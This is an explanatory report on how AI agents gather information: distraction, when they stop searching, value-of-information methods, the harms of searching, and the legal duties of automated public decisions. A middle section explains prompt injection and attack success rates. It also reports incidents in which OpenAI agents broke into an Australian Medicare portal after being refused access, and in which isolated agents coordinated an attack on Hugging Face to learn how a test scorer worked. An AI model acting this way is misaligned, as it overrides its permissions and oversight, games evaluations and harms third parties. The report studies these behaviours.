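Tran and Saparov (2026), in *GraphNIAH*, found something similar with eight models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash. The models read descriptions of scientific papers and the works they cite, and had to say whether a chain of citations connected two of them. All the papers were too recent to have been in the models' training data. When the chain was 16 or 32 papers long, the GPT-5.6 and Qwen3.5 models did no better than guessing, mostly because they answered "no". Four of the eight models never correctly counted how many papers were connected to a given one.

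Every fact the models needed was in the context, and Tran and Saparov think the models often stopped following the citations too soon. Accuracy did not reliably change with the kind of distracting text or with how much the models reasoned. These failures are closer to R1's mistake with the bomb than to distraction. A short program could solve such a problem, so an agent that can write and run code may not need to trace the citations itself.

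Neither Arjmandi nor Tran and Saparov tested GPT-6 Astra, the best model on Eisner's hidden-question puzzles. It may have even less trouble with unrelated text, but that would need testing, particularly with long contexts full of passages on the right subject.

### What leaving text out costs

Arjmandi also shortened the same contexts by cutting out the middle, regardless of relevance. With a quarter of the text left, GPT-5.5 fell from 92% to 31% on BABILong and Opus 4.7 from 72% to 28%. Keeping all the irrelevant text barely lowered these two models' scores, while losing relevant text along with it lowered them far more.

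The blind cuts are an extreme case, because fewer than 1% of the shortened contexts still contained all the facts. But the careful cuts were also unrealistic, because Arjmandi knew how the test was built and could therefore tell which sentences to keep. An agent has to judge relevance for itself. In a third test, where the model had to reproduce a particular reply from a long conversation, even careful cuts that removed only the supposedly irrelevant exchanges significantly lowered Sonnet 4.6's score.

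Some tasks also require the agent to read everything, such as counting the positive reviews in a set. Text that doesn't contain the answer can still help. In Kukreja and colleagues' example, putting "The capital of France is Paris" before the question about Germany raised the score for "Berlin" by 1.8, presumably because it showed the model what kind of answer to give.

An agent deciding whether to read a document should weigh the chance that it helps against how much it hurts otherwise. Suppose an agent has a 60% chance of correctly judging whether a software update will work on a particular computer. Long release notes might contain a fact that would raise this to 90%, but if they don't, reading them will lower the agent's accuracy by 10 points. The agent should read them only if the chance that they contain the fact is above 25%, the point at which the expected gain (0.25 × 30) equals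 the expected loss (0.75 × 10). If useless notes would lower its accuracy by only 1 point, a chance of just over 3% is enough. As models become harder to distract, it makes sense for them to read more.

An agent can also read a document without keeping all of it in the context when it answers. Du and colleagues asked a model to copy out the relevant facts, then gave it only those facts and the question. With about 26,000 tokens of essays in the original context, this raised Mistral-7B's accuracy on arithmetic problems from 35.5% to 66.7%. GPT-4o, which was already fairly good at finding answers among many documents, gained at most 4 points.

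This method works only if the model copies out the right facts. An agent that copied out only the sentences mentioning the "old reports" folder would still miss the note about payroll.

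## Do AI agents stop searching at the right time?

AI agents often stop searching at the wrong time. Some keep using a search tool after recognising that its results are useless, and others answer before they have seen anything useful. Most of the evidence comes from small models and artificial tasks, but Claude Sonnet 5 made both mistakes in the same experiment.

### Search, ask or act

At each step, an agent can look for more information, ask its user, or act. In the software-update example, installing at once has an expected utility of 4. Running a test first raises this to 6.1, after subtracting 1 for the test. Suppose the agent could also ask the system's owner, who knows whether the update is faulty, but interrupting her reduces utility by 4. Asking her straight away has an expected utility of 9 − 4 = 5, so the agent should run the test first.

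If the update passes the test, installing it has an expected utility of 8.55. The owner's answer would raise this to 9.76, which isn't enough to justify interrupting her, so the agent should install. If the test flags the update, an agent that doesn't ask would leave it alone and get 0. Asking has an expected utility of 5.3 − 4 = 1.3, so the agent should ask. An agent that asks after a pass is over-searching, which means continuing to gather information after the expected benefit has fallen below the utility lost by gathering it. An agent that rejects a flagged update without asking has stopped too soon.

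### A search tool that stops working

Outside such examples, it is hard to know whether one more search would have helped. Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, solved this problem by making a search tool fail on purpose. Each question came with ten Wikipedia paragraphs to search, and answering it required combining facts from two of them. The agent could take up to eight actions, including giving its answer. When the tool failed, it returned a paragraph from another question's set.

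In the six conditions, the tool always worked; always failed; failed for only the first one, two or three results; or worked twice and then failed for good. If the conditions are equally common and the first result is useless, the chance that the tool will recover is 3/4. It falls to 2/3 after two useless results, 1/2 after three and zero after four. An agent that had this information would have no reason to search again after four failures at the start. The agents didn't have it, so some extra searching was reasonable.

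After each result, the researchers asked the agent, in a copy of the conversation, whether the result had been useful, so the question couldn't affect what the agent did next. Every model whose judgments they recorded called a failing tool's results useless 97% to 100% of the time. Yet after five such judgments in a row, five of the seven agents answered at most 7% of questions and usually kept searching until they ran out of actions.

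Given a tool that always failed, Claude Haiku 4.5 made five of these judgments in a row on 284 of 300 questions. When the researchers forced it to answer at that point, it answered 114 of them (40%) correctly. When they let it continue, it ran out of actions on 282 of the 284 and got none right.

Those 114 answers came from the model's memory, because the tool had returned nothing useful. A model can recall facts from Wikipedia, but not the contents of a user's files. If an agent's searches about the "old reports" folder keep failing, it should stop and tell the user instead of guessing that the folder is safe to delete.

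The agents might have kept going because they expected more searching to help. To check, Zhang and colleagues asked three small models to estimate their chance of success if they continued and if they answered immediately. The models' estimates were wrong in different directions, and the models often didn't act on them. Llama-3.1-8B's estimates favoured answering at 595 decision points, but it answered at only 32 of them.

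### Evidence or the clock?

Suppose an agent always answers at its sixth action, whatever it has found. If the tool fails from the start, the agent will have seen a long run of useless results by then, so it will seem to have stopped because of them. Zhang and colleagues avoid this mistake by comparing histories of the same length. For example, an agent might have judged all of its first five results useless, or it might have judged the second one useful and the other four useless. Their measure is a difference between two probabilities:

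P(answer | every result so far judged useless) − P(answer | latest result judged useless, an earlier one useful)

If an agent answers 40% of the time in the first case and 10% in the second, it scores +0.30. An agent that always answers at its sixth action scores zero, because it is equally likely to answer in both cases.

Without help, the four open models the researchers measured scored between −0.11 and −0.02. A negative score doesn't necessarily indicate a mistake, since an agent that found something useful earlier may have a good reason to answer. The researchers therefore also estimated the effect of useless results separately from that of earlier useful ones. For the three smaller models, each additional result judged useless lowered the probability of answering by only 1 to 2 percentage points.

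The measure also can't detect an agent that would keep searching for longer than the experiment allows. A simulated agent that would stop after seven useless results scored zero because it reached the limit of eight actions first. The researchers also chose the measure after seeing some of their results, although its predictions then held on 300 new questions.

### Telling an agent when to stop

The original instructions didn't mention the limit of eight actions or explain that a missing answer counted as wrong. When Zhang and colleagues added this information and a countdown, the three small models answered much more often, but with a failing tool they gave 51% to 79% of their answers at the last possible action. When the researchers doubled the limit to 16, the models typically waited until the sixteenth action to answer. They made about twice as many searches with a failing tool but were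 no more successful.

Telling the agents in the prompt to answer after five useless results in a row worked only partly for Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-32B and Claude Haiku 4.5. The other two models tested answered early regardless of how they had judged the results. In case the agents were losing count, the researchers also showed the small models a running total of the results they had judged useless, but this didn't make them stop.

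Deducting 0.05 points for each search, with 1 point for a correct answer, had mixed results. The small models did no better than with the limit alone. Claude Haiku 4.5's average success over the six conditions rose from 51.8% to 66.3%, though it answered almost every question regardless of the evidence. The 66.3% was also higher than the 61.1% it achieved when software forced it to stop. However, the researchers had since fixed formatting errors and cut-off answers that affected about 4% to 5% of the earlier runs, which could account for most of that lead.

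### Letting the software decide

The researchers' remedy takes the decision to stop searching away from the model. After five useless judgments in a row, the software running the agent removes every action except answering. The table shows average success over the six conditions.

| Model | No help | Limit stated | Enforced stop | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 19.2% | 32.8% | 23.7% | 37.5% |
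| Llama-3.1-8B | 26.3% | 31.2% | 32.8% | 33.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 44.8% | 46.4% | 47.4% | 47.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | 50.9% | 58.1% | 57.2% | 57.8% |

On the same 300 questions, the enforced stop raised Claude Haiku 4.5's score from 50.1% to 59.8%. Claude Sonnet 5's score rose from 63.2% to 65.3%, but it was tested on only 100 questions, so this gain could be due to chance.

Telling agents the limit often helped about as much as enforcing a stop, and for Qwen2.5-7B it helped considerably more. But the enforced stop has the advantage of not depending on a deadline. When the limit doubled, agents with the enforced stop still answered at the same point, while the small models that only knew the limit kept searching. The rule needs a judgment after every result, which could be expensive, but the software can often find that judgment in the agent's written reasoning. For three of the four open models, a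 simple keyword search of that reasoning kept average success within about one percentage point of the original rule's.

Five failures was a good threshold for this experiment because the tool never recovered after more than three. When Zhang and colleagues let the tool recover after five, the enforced stop cut Qwen3-8B's success from 41.0% to 19.7% because the model had to answer just before the tool started working. Real tools may also fail less obviously, for example by returning outdated information. When the researchers replaced the unrelated paragraphs with ones on the right subject, the open models recognised useless results less reliably (84% to 97% of the time) and still usually failed to stop.

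In another test, the researchers gave agents a slower backup search that always worked. When the main tool always failed, Llama-3.1-8B switched to the backup by its fourth action on only 17% of questions. It got 5% of all the questions right, compared with 50% when the main tool worked. Qwen3-32B switched by its fourth action on 95% of questions.

### Acting too soon

Qwen2.5-7B's main problem was stopping too early. When the tool always failed, it still answered about half the questions, typically after a single useless result. This habit lowered its accuracy when the tool failed only once and then recovered, to 16.0%, compared with 42.7% when the tool worked throughout. Telling the model about the limit raised its accuracy after a single failure to 40.7%, apparently because the limit showed that there was time to try again.

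More reasoning can make a model answer sooner. Zhang and colleagues ran Qwen3-32B with its thinking mode on, which lets it reason at length before each action. When the tool failed twice and then recovered, the model answered before seeing any real result on 47% of questions, compared with 2% with the mode off. Thinking still raised its average success over four conditions from 46.4% to 54.0%, probably because without thinking it often never answered. Once the model knew the limit, it answered most questions with or without thinking, and thinking lowered its success from 57.6% to 52.5%.

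Claude Sonnet 5 sometimes stopped too early and sometimes too late. When the tool recovered after three failures, the model answered before seeing a real result on 17 of 100 questions. When the tool always failed, the enforced stop took effect on 65 questions, and without that stop the model ran out of actions on 29 of them. It still did better than the other agents, and its decisions to stop depended partly on the evidence.

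Not all these early answers were bad decisions. An agent can't know that a tool is about to recover, and its answer from memory may be right. The results don't show how the strongest current agents behave, since the researchers used newer models such as Claude Fable 5.1 only to label data.

### Teaching a model when it knows enough

One remedy is to train a model on examples of good and bad stopping points. Liu, Qu and colleagues (2025) did this in *CaRT*, using simulated doctor-patient conversations. They looked for moments when one more question and answer made a correct diagnosis much more likely, then replaced that last exchange with a less useful one.

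Suppose a patient has panic attacks. In one version of the conversation, the last question reveals that her symptoms come on suddenly with intense fear, and the model learns to stop. In the other, the last question is about her diet, and the model learns to continue. The conversations are otherwise identical and have the same length, so the model can't learn to stop just because a conversation is long. GPT-4o also wrote an explanation of each decision for the model to learn from.

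Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small model, to decide when to stop while a separate model asked the questions. In three conversations they examined closely, the original model rarely stopped, however much the patient had revealed. Ordinary training on randomly chosen examples made it more likely to stop as the conversation got longer, whatever the patient said. After training on the pairs, it tended to stop when the decisive answer arrived. This version also diagnosed more patients correctly than a rule that always stopped after a fixed number of questions, matched to the model's average. On skin conditions, which weren't part of its training, its advantage was smaller, but the other two versions did worse than the fixed rule.

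The written explanations may not have helped much. In a test of whether conversations contained enough information to stop, the original model was right 56.7% of the time. Training on pairs alone raised this to 84.9%, while training on pairs with explanations raised it only to 66.3%. Liu and colleagues point out that a simple classifier trained on the models' internal activity did better for the version with explanations, 77.4% against 64.5%. That comparison used only about 31 conversations, so the difference could easily be chance.

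The method also needs someone to define "enough" information. In this test, it meant enough for another small model, Llama-3.1-8B, to usually make the diagnosis. A better diagnostician might need fewer questions, and real patients may give vaguer answers than simulated ones. The method isn't limited to conversations, since in a second test it helped a 1.7-billion-parameter model solve more competition mathematics problems with less reasoning.

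### Deciding whether to ask the user

An agent can also calculate what each question is worth. Suppose someone asks an agent to book a flight to London. The agent thinks there is a 60% chance that she wants the cheapest flight and a 40% chance that she wants a direct one. The right flight is worth 10 and the wrong one nothing. Booking the cheapest flight now has an expected utility of 6, while asking first guarantees 10, so the question is worth 4. If the right flight were worth only 1, the question would be worth 0.4. An agent that asks whenever it is less than 80% confident would ask in both cases.

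Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, had GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash estimate the value of each question before asking it. The model estimates how likely each possible preference is, predicts the user's answers, and calculates how much they would improve its choice. It asks the most valuable question if the expected benefit outweighs the burden of asking, and otherwise acts. This method needs no extra training.

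The tasks were a guessing game about animals, medical diagnosis, choosing flights, and shopping from incomplete instructions. The method matched or beat the best alternative in 18 of 20 comparisons, even though the researchers had tuned the alternatives for each setting. But it did worse when asking questions carried a high penalty. The table shows total utility with Gemini on a mixture of animal and medical cases, where a correct diagnosis was worth ten times as much as a correct animal guess.

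| Cost per question | Best alternative | Calculating each question's value |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 8.30 | 8.64 |
| 0.02 | 6.88 | 7.72 |
| 0.05 | 3.65 | 5.01 |
| 0.10 | 2.28 | 1.38 |
| 0.20 | 0 | −0.96 |

When each question carried a penalty of 0.20, the best alternative to the method was to ask nothing. A method that valued questions correctly should do at least as well on average, so this one probably overestimated what it would learn by asking. A likely cause is that the models' probabilities were unreliable. Dong and colleagues found that they were less accurate for diagnoses than for animals. Looking only one question ahead can't explain the problem, because it should make an agent ask too few questions.

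The researchers also supplied the possible questions and actions in advance, and set the penalty for asking each question. A real agent would have to think of a useful question itself and guess how much its user minds being interrupted, which may be a lot for an expert who gets the same question five times a day.

### Giving the model odds and prices

A model might also do the calculation itself if given the right numbers. *Calibrate-Then-Act* (Ding, Tomlin and Durrett, 2026) tested this on a version of Pandora's problem in which a prize is hidden in one of three boxes. The agent can check boxes for the prize before choosing one, but each check shrinks the prize.

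Suppose the boxes contain the prize with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. If each check shrinks the prize by 20%, choosing the first box immediately is worth 0.6 on average. If the agent checks that box first, the cases where the prize is there contribute 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48. In the other cases, the agent should also check the second box, which will show where the prize is. This adds 0.4 × 0.64, or about 0.26, for a total of 0.74, so checking is better. If each check halves the prize, the best plan that starts with a check is worth only 0.45, so the agent should choose immediately.

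Qwen3-8B followed the best strategy in 23% of games without the probabilities and 94% with them. The 23% is a slightly unfair measure of the model, because nobody could reliably find the best strategy without knowing the probabilities. The model also needed its thinking mode, without which it followed the best strategy only 20% of the time even when given the probabilities. This may be one reason why a stated price had so little effect on the small models with the failing search tool. They weren't using a thinking mode and hadn't been told how likely the tool was to recover.

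On more realistic tasks the gains were small. In one, Qwen3-8B could answer a factual question from memory or search first. Searching reduced the reward for a correct answer. Without thinking, the model searched 97.7% of the time. This gave it the highest accuracy, 61.9%, but the reductions for searching left it with an average reward of only 0.244. Thinking lowered the search rate to 61.4% and raised the average reward to 0.283. Adding an estimate of the model's chance of being right without a search raised the reward only to 0.293.

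The model's stated confidence differed from its actual accuracy by an average of about 62 percentage points. Ding and colleagues used past questions to convert the stated confidence into a realistic probability, which reduced the gap to about 3 points. Without such a correction, an agent that uses its stated confidence to decide whether to search could make serious mistakes.

In another task, the model had to guess a data file's format from its name, and could run a test before trying to read the file. After reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results, the model tested first every time, even when the penalty for testing was relatively high. Giving it the probability of each format during training made it adapt to the penalty, but the average reward rose only from 0.259 to 0.268.

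### Practice on problems with known answers

Reinforcement learning may work better with more varied practice. In *Verifiable Hidden Dynamics Play*, Shen, Fan and colleagues (2026) generated 3,300 practice environments, each by solving a mathematical problem, such as how much stock to order, and then having a language model turn it into a realistic scenario with tools. The agent must use the tools to find the relevant numbers. The researchers already know the best possible result, so they can score the agent without a human or model judge. A score of 0 means the agent did no better than a simple default strategy, and 1 means it did as well as possible with full information.

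Training raised Qwen3.6-35B-A3B's average score on five types of problem from 0.204 to 0.815. In some examples, the trained model was better at deciding when to stop searching. In one, the original model wrote that it needed to inspect the available items, but acted after inspecting only four of the eight. The trained model inspected all eight before planning and got a perfect score.

In another case, the original model searched too much. Both models identified the same leading option, but only the trained one stopped before the search used up more than the result was worth.

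Most of the improvement in the average score probably came from other skills, though. When Shen and colleagues revealed all the hidden numbers at the start, leaving the agent nothing to search for, the original model scored only 0.231. It scored 0.962 when it received the same problems in writing and only had to calculate an answer. Its main difficulty was carrying out a plan over many steps. Training improved this, raising the score with the numbers revealed to 0.875.

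The trained model also did better in a simulation of running online shops for a year, where its final balance averaged 182,844 over five runs, compared with 54,294 before training. This suggests that the training helps outside the generated environments, but the final balance doesn't measure whether the model got better at stopping its searches at the right time.

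## Can gathering information do harm of its own?

Gathering information can do harm even if an agent stops searching at the right time, because every search is also an action. A web page may contain instructions from someone who wants to hijack the agent, and a database may belong to someone who has refused it access. Even an ordinary question can reveal a secret to the person who answers it, or waste that person's time. The calculations so far have mostly counted the time, effort and money that the agent and its user spend on a search, not these other harms.

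### Sources that mislead on purpose

Suppose a test has flagged the software update, so the probability of a fault is 0.47. The agent then finds a forum post reporting that the update passed a second, independent test. If the post is honest, installing is now slightly better than not installing. But an attacker who wanted people to install a faulty update would write the same post. An agent that trusted a fake post would install the flagged update, for an expected utility of −18.2. With these numbers, the agent should not install the update if the chance that the post is fake is more than about 0.3%.

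An ideal agent would estimate how often such posts are fake and weigh them accordingly, so reading them wouldn't lower its expected utility. Text that changes what the agent is trying to do is a worse problem.

A language model reads its user's instructions and the pages it opens in the same context. Developers train models to obey the user and treat everything else as information, but a model can mistake that information for instructions. Anyone who can put text where an agent will read it, such as in an email or a product review, can therefore try to give it instructions. Security researchers call this prompt injection. For example, a hotel's web page might include text instructing any AI agent that reads it to recommend that hotel, or to forward the user's emails to a stranger.

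Distractors lower a model's accuracy by accident, whereas an attacker can keep rewriting a page until it hijacks the agent reading it. The hijacked agent may still reason well, but it does so for someone else's benefit. Good's theorem doesn't rule out this harm, because it assumes that an agent's utilities stay the same after it gathers information.

### How often the attacks succeed

The best models now resist most of these attacks in tests, but others don't. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched a public tracker that compares models from many developers. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, attackers with up to 15 attempts succeeded 2.3% of the time against Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 94.3% of the time against Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, which anyone can download and run. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve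 Higher Scores* gives a figure of 64.7% for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro.

Anthropic published similar results for its Claude Opus 5 model in a system card, the company's report on how it tested the model. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that the attacks failed in all 129 scenarios where the model used a web browser. In a more general test by Gray Swan, 2.0% of attacks succeeded within 15 attempts, compared with 5.5% for the earlier Opus 4.8.

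These low rates may understate the risk. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) reports that the company's latest models have saturated the commonly used tests, meaning they score too well for the tests to reveal much. Real attackers can also try methods that no test includes.

Success rates also depend on what the agent is doing. VentureBeat reports that for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, all 200 attempts failed in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the rate reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt.

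### Why reading more adds to the risk

An agent that reads more sources gives attackers more chances. Suppose each source has a 0.1% chance of misleading the agent, independently of the others. The probability that at least one of n sources succeeds is

1 − 0.999ⁿ

If each source independently has a 0.1% chance of deceiving an agent, the chance that at least one will do so is about 1% for ten sources, 9.5% for 100 and 63% for 1,000. An agent that reads everything it can find will probably be deceived at some point, even though each source seems almost perfectly safe.

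The 0.1% is the chance that a source is hostile multiplied by the chance that its attack works. If attacks work 5% of the time, one source in 50 would have to be hostile. That is probably too pessimistic for ordinary web pages, though perhaps not for an inbox that anyone can write to. If only one source in 1,000 were hostile, the chance of at least one successful attack across 1,000 sources would be about 5%.

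Attacks aren't really independent, either. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports how often attackers succeeded against an older model when given more attempts. The last column shows the rate the formula predicts from the success rate of a single attempt.

| Attempts | Measured | If attempts were independent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38% |
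| 100 | 63% | 99% |

The formula is roughly right for ten attempts, but its estimate for 100 is much too high, probably because some attacks keep failing however often the attacker tries them. The same could be true of an agent reading 1,000 pages, though the average would still be one successful attack per 1,000 pages. If successes cluster, more searches will contain no successful attacks, but the rest will contain several.

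### Information the agent has no right to

An agent can also do harm by looking for information it isn't authorised to have. In June 2026, OpenAI was using an internal agent to research medical spending, without the usual safeguards of its public models. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the agent tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health system, and retrieved non-public data there. If it had respected the first refusal, it would have had to do without the data or tell its user what was missing.

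A completeness requirement could encourage this behaviour if "available" covers whatever an agent can get. The better an agent is at breaking into computer systems, the more information would count as available. The requirement therefore has to exclude information the agent has no permission to obtain, however relevant it is.

The direct harm seems to have been small. Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA* (2026) reports that the data were aggregate statistics and that the government believes the agent didn't access personal information. OpenAI's own review found no evidence that the agent had opened patient records. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese calls the direct implications minor but the incident "completely unacceptable" in Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). By September, the government knew of at least four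 cases of OpenAI agents accessing its sites.

OpenAI took almost two months to notice the breach, and nearly another month to tell Services Australia, the agency that ran the portal. OpenAI now monitors models in real time during testing. Its chief strategy officer told a parliamentary committee that this had allowed the company to tell the state of New South Wales within 48 hours about another case of improper access.

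In November the Australian government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review into the breach. CNA's *Australia tightens AI oversight rules after OpenAI agent breached government website* reports that the government will require AI companies to report such incidents immediately. However, EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that the published review only recommends that officials consider reporting rules and creates no new duty.

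In July, a much larger group of OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were taking a test of their ability to break into software. Some of the tasks were impossible by mistake, and the agents given those tasks looked for ways to cheat. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another exchanged messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that their main aim seemed to be understanding how the test's automated scorer worked, not stealing the answers.

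The agents could already produce answers that would pass, but they held back because they thought the scorer would also check how they had obtained the answers. METR understands that OpenAI never implemented this check. An agent that wanted only to pass would have submitted its answer immediately if it had known the truth about the scorer, so that information was very valuable to it. A value-of-information calculation can therefore favor a break-in if its utilities leave out the harm to other people.

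Including that harm may not be enough, because the agent still has to estimate it correctly. A firm rule against unauthorised access doesn't depend on the agent's estimate, but it will sometimes forbid something that everyone involved would have welcomed, as in some of Levine and colleagues' invented cases. In many such cases, asking and waiting would cause only a short delay, whereas an agent that wrongly goes ahead can do damage that nobody notices for months. The agent also has to follow the rule, and METR found that agents joined the attack even though they recognised it was outside the scope of their tasks.

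METR's account of their motives isn't certain. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI and relied on often unreliable AI agents to analyse over a thousand very long transcripts. OpenAI could also redact non-public information, although METR says OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions except where the report notes this. According to The Decoder, METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents acted against their users' intentions, broke out of test environments or faked results, so these events weren't isolated. Anthropic told the Australian committee that it had checked hundreds of millions of records and found no similar intrusions into Australian sites.

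### What a question gives away

A question is evidence about the person who wants the answer. Suppose 2% of a company's employees are pregnant. In a given month, half of them ask the personnel office about parental leave, as do 1% of the other employees. An agent emails the office to ask about leave for one named employee. By Bayes' theorem, the probability that she is pregnant rises to

0.02 × 0.5 / (0.02 × 0.5 + 0.98 × 0.01) ≈ 0.51

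The agent has given her employer good reason to suspect something she may not have told anyone. It could have downloaded the whole staff handbook instead, which people consult for all sorts of reasons, and found the rules on leave there. In this case, collecting more information than the agent needs protects her privacy. (The legal principle of data minimisation, which limits the collection of personal data, is no obstacle, because the handbook doesn't contain any.)

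Questions can also weaken a user's position in a negotiation. An agent buying a used car for a user might ask whether the seller can deliver it by Friday. Suppose the answer would save the user $20 on average, but half the time the seller guesses that she is in a hurry and charges $100 more. Asking then costs her $30 on average.

People and services also have to spend time answering agents' questions. Suppose an agent phones 30 clinics to find the earliest appointment, and each call takes a receptionist two minutes. That is an hour of staff time for one patient. If 500 patients have agents that do the same, each clinic spends almost 17 hours on the phone. One patient may get an earlier appointment this way, but when everyone does it, the clinics have mostly the same appointments to offer and less time to run them. An agent that considers only its own time and its user's will make too many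 calls.

An unauthorised search can impose a much larger burden. After OpenAI reported the Medicare breach, Services Australia's security staff worked for days, including overnight, to confirm and investigate it. According to the Albanian news report *Australia forcon mbikëqyrjen e inteligjencës artificiale pas shkeljes së faqes qeveritare*, the agency has shut down the portal permanently and is moving its public data to another site.

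### Safeguards and the facts they miss

The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) warns in its guidance on using AI for cyber security that poorly designed AI systems can create new ways to attack an organisation. It names excessive access to systems, reliance on untrusted inputs, and automated actions without adequate safeguards. Organisations can reduce these risks, but a more tightly restricted agent will sometimes miss a fact it needed.

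The simplest safeguard is to give an agent access only to what its task requires. An agent that tidies old files doesn't normally need payroll records, and if it can't open them, an attacker who hijacks it can't make it leak them. But this agent also couldn't read the note about payroll's use of the archive drive, so it might delete the "old reports" folder without realising it had missed any information.

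Limiting what an agent can do may allow it to read more. Suppose each page has a 0.1% chance of hijacking the agent and typically improves its decision by 0.5 units. If a hijacked agent could do 1,000 units of damage by installing software and sending out files, the expected loss is 1 unit per page, so the page isn't worth reading. Now suppose a separate agent reads the page and can only send back a summary. If hijacked, it could still send a false summary, but if the worst result is a faulty update that does 50 units of damage, the expected loss is only 0.05 units and the page is worth reading. However, the summary might omit information that the main agent needed.

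An organisation can also restrict an agent to trusted sources, such as the software company's own website. Suppose forum users warn of half the faulty updates before the company does, and never raise false alarms. An agent that would otherwise install every update would avoid an average loss of 0.1 × 0.5 × 50 = 2.5 per update by heeding these warnings. It loses this benefit if it may read only the company's website.

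A compromise is for the agent to run a test when it finds a forum warning, but not to base its decision on the warning alone. Fake posts could then delay an installation but not cause one. That is usually a good compromise, although an attacker who is already exploiting a security hole would benefit from delaying the update that closes it.

Provenance checks establish who wrote something and whether anyone has changed it since. A digital signature, for example, can show that a notice came from the software company, but not that the notice is true. An honest warning from an anonymous user will also fail the check.

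Developers also add safeguards meant to detect or block hostile instructions. Anthropic reports that improved safeguards reduced the success rate of attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 in its browser tests from 8.0% to 1.4%. Safeguards helped much less when Opus 4.6 operated a graphical interface, where the success rate by the 200th attempt fell only from 78.6% to 57.1%. Blocking harmless pages is a drawback of safeguards, and these rates don't measure how often it happens.

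An agent can recover some of what it misses by reporting what it couldn't check, or by asking someone who has access. Before deleting the folder, for instance, it could ask the payroll manager whether any of her programs use the archive drive, and learn what it needs to know without seeing anyone's salary.

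## What must an automated public decision consider, and what must it leave out?

Public authorities have long had a limited duty to consider all relevant information. In England, officials must consider what the law makes relevant, ignore what it makes irrelevant, and make reasonable inquiries before they decide. European data rules also set a minimum and a maximum for how much information is used, and discrimination law forbids some uses of facts even when those facts predict accurately.

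### Considerations that are required, forbidden or optional

The *Wednesbury* case of 1947 concerned a council that let a cinema open on Sundays only if it kept out children under 15. Lord Greene said that when an Act of Parliament gives an authority a choice, the authority must consider whatever the Act expressly or implicitly makes relevant and ignore irrelevant matters. One of his examples of breaking this rule was dismissing a teacher for having red hair.

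Many facts are neither required nor forbidden, and officials may decide whether to consider them. A court will intervene only if leaving a fact out was irrational. In a 2020 case about a third runway at Heathrow, the UK Supreme Court accepted that the transport secretary could leave some of the warming effects of aircraft other than those of carbon dioxide to a later stage of planning.

This avoids the problem Carnap noticed, that almost everything is slightly relevant to almost everything else. An official deciding on a parking permit may have to consider whether the applicant is a resident of the street, because the scheme requires it. She may be free to consider a neighbour's letter, but must ignore the applicant's politics.

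Considering a fact doesn't mean giving it any particular weight. In a 1995 planning case, the House of Lords held that decision-makers choose how much weight to give a relevant consideration, and may give it none if that is rational. A statistical model that evaluates a variable and assigns it zero weight may therefore be lawful as well as accurate.

### Breaking the rule in both directions

In the lecture *AI and Public Law*, UK Supreme Court justice Sales (2025) says that automated systems can lead officials to consider too little or too much. An official who follows a system's recommendation and ignores other things that should affect the decision has left out relevant considerations. If she uses the recommendation for a decision it wasn't designed to support, she may have considered something irrelevant.

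Suppose 1% of 100,000 benefit claims are fraudulent, and a system flags 80% of the fraudulent claims and 5% of the honest ones. It will flag 5,750 claims, of which 800, or 14%, are fraudulent. A flag may be a good reason to check a claim more closely, but an official who refused every flagged claim would refuse 4,950 honest ones. She would probably also break both parts of the rule, by treating a tool for choosing which claims to check as proof of fraud and by ignoring what was in the claimants' files.

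In *Administrative law and the machines of government*, Cobbe (2019) used administrative law, data protection law and a technical account of machine learning to work out what courts should ask about automated decision-making systems. She wrote that it was unclear how English administrative law would apply to them. Sales cites her for the view that courts may find automation inappropriate when officials have to judge cases individually. Any claimant may have a relevant circumstance that the system's training didn't cover, and the official must not refuse to consider it.

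Sales suggests that courts should examine whether officials have considered four matters:

- whether each input has a justifiable link to the purpose of the decision
- how accurately the system performs in real use
- how important the facts outside the system are
- how uncertain the causal links are between the inputs and the prediction

These are a judge's suggestions in a lecture, so they don't bind any court. They would also be hard to apply to a system that nobody outside the authority understands. Sales therefore thinks that when there are signs of a systemic problem, courts could require the authority to explain how its system works, instead of expecting the claimant to prove that it is flawed.

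### How much an official has to find out

An official can weigh all the information she has and still know too little. English courts address this through the duty of reasonable inquiry, which comes from a 1976 dispute over schools in Tameside. *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs* (Huq, 2026) explains that a newly elected council there decided to keep its grammar schools and had little time to select pupils for them. The education secretary thought this unreasonable, partly because teachers had threatened not to cooperate, and ordered the council to return to an earlier plan.

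Lord Diplock asked whether the minister had put the right question to himself and taken reasonable steps to get the information he needed to answer it. The minister knew about the teachers' threat but had not found out whether the council could select pupils reasonably well without them, so he had not adequately informed himself.

The duty to make inquiries is quite weak. In a 2014 case about where to rebury King Richard III, the High Court held that the authority decides what inquiries to make, and that a court will intervene only if no reasonable authority could have thought it had enough information. Showing that another inquiry would have been sensible isn't enough. An official can therefore lawfully skip an inquiry even when the information is expected to be worth more than the cost of getting it. However, the Court of Appeal said in 2019 that having the relevant information matters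 more when the official has a wider choice.

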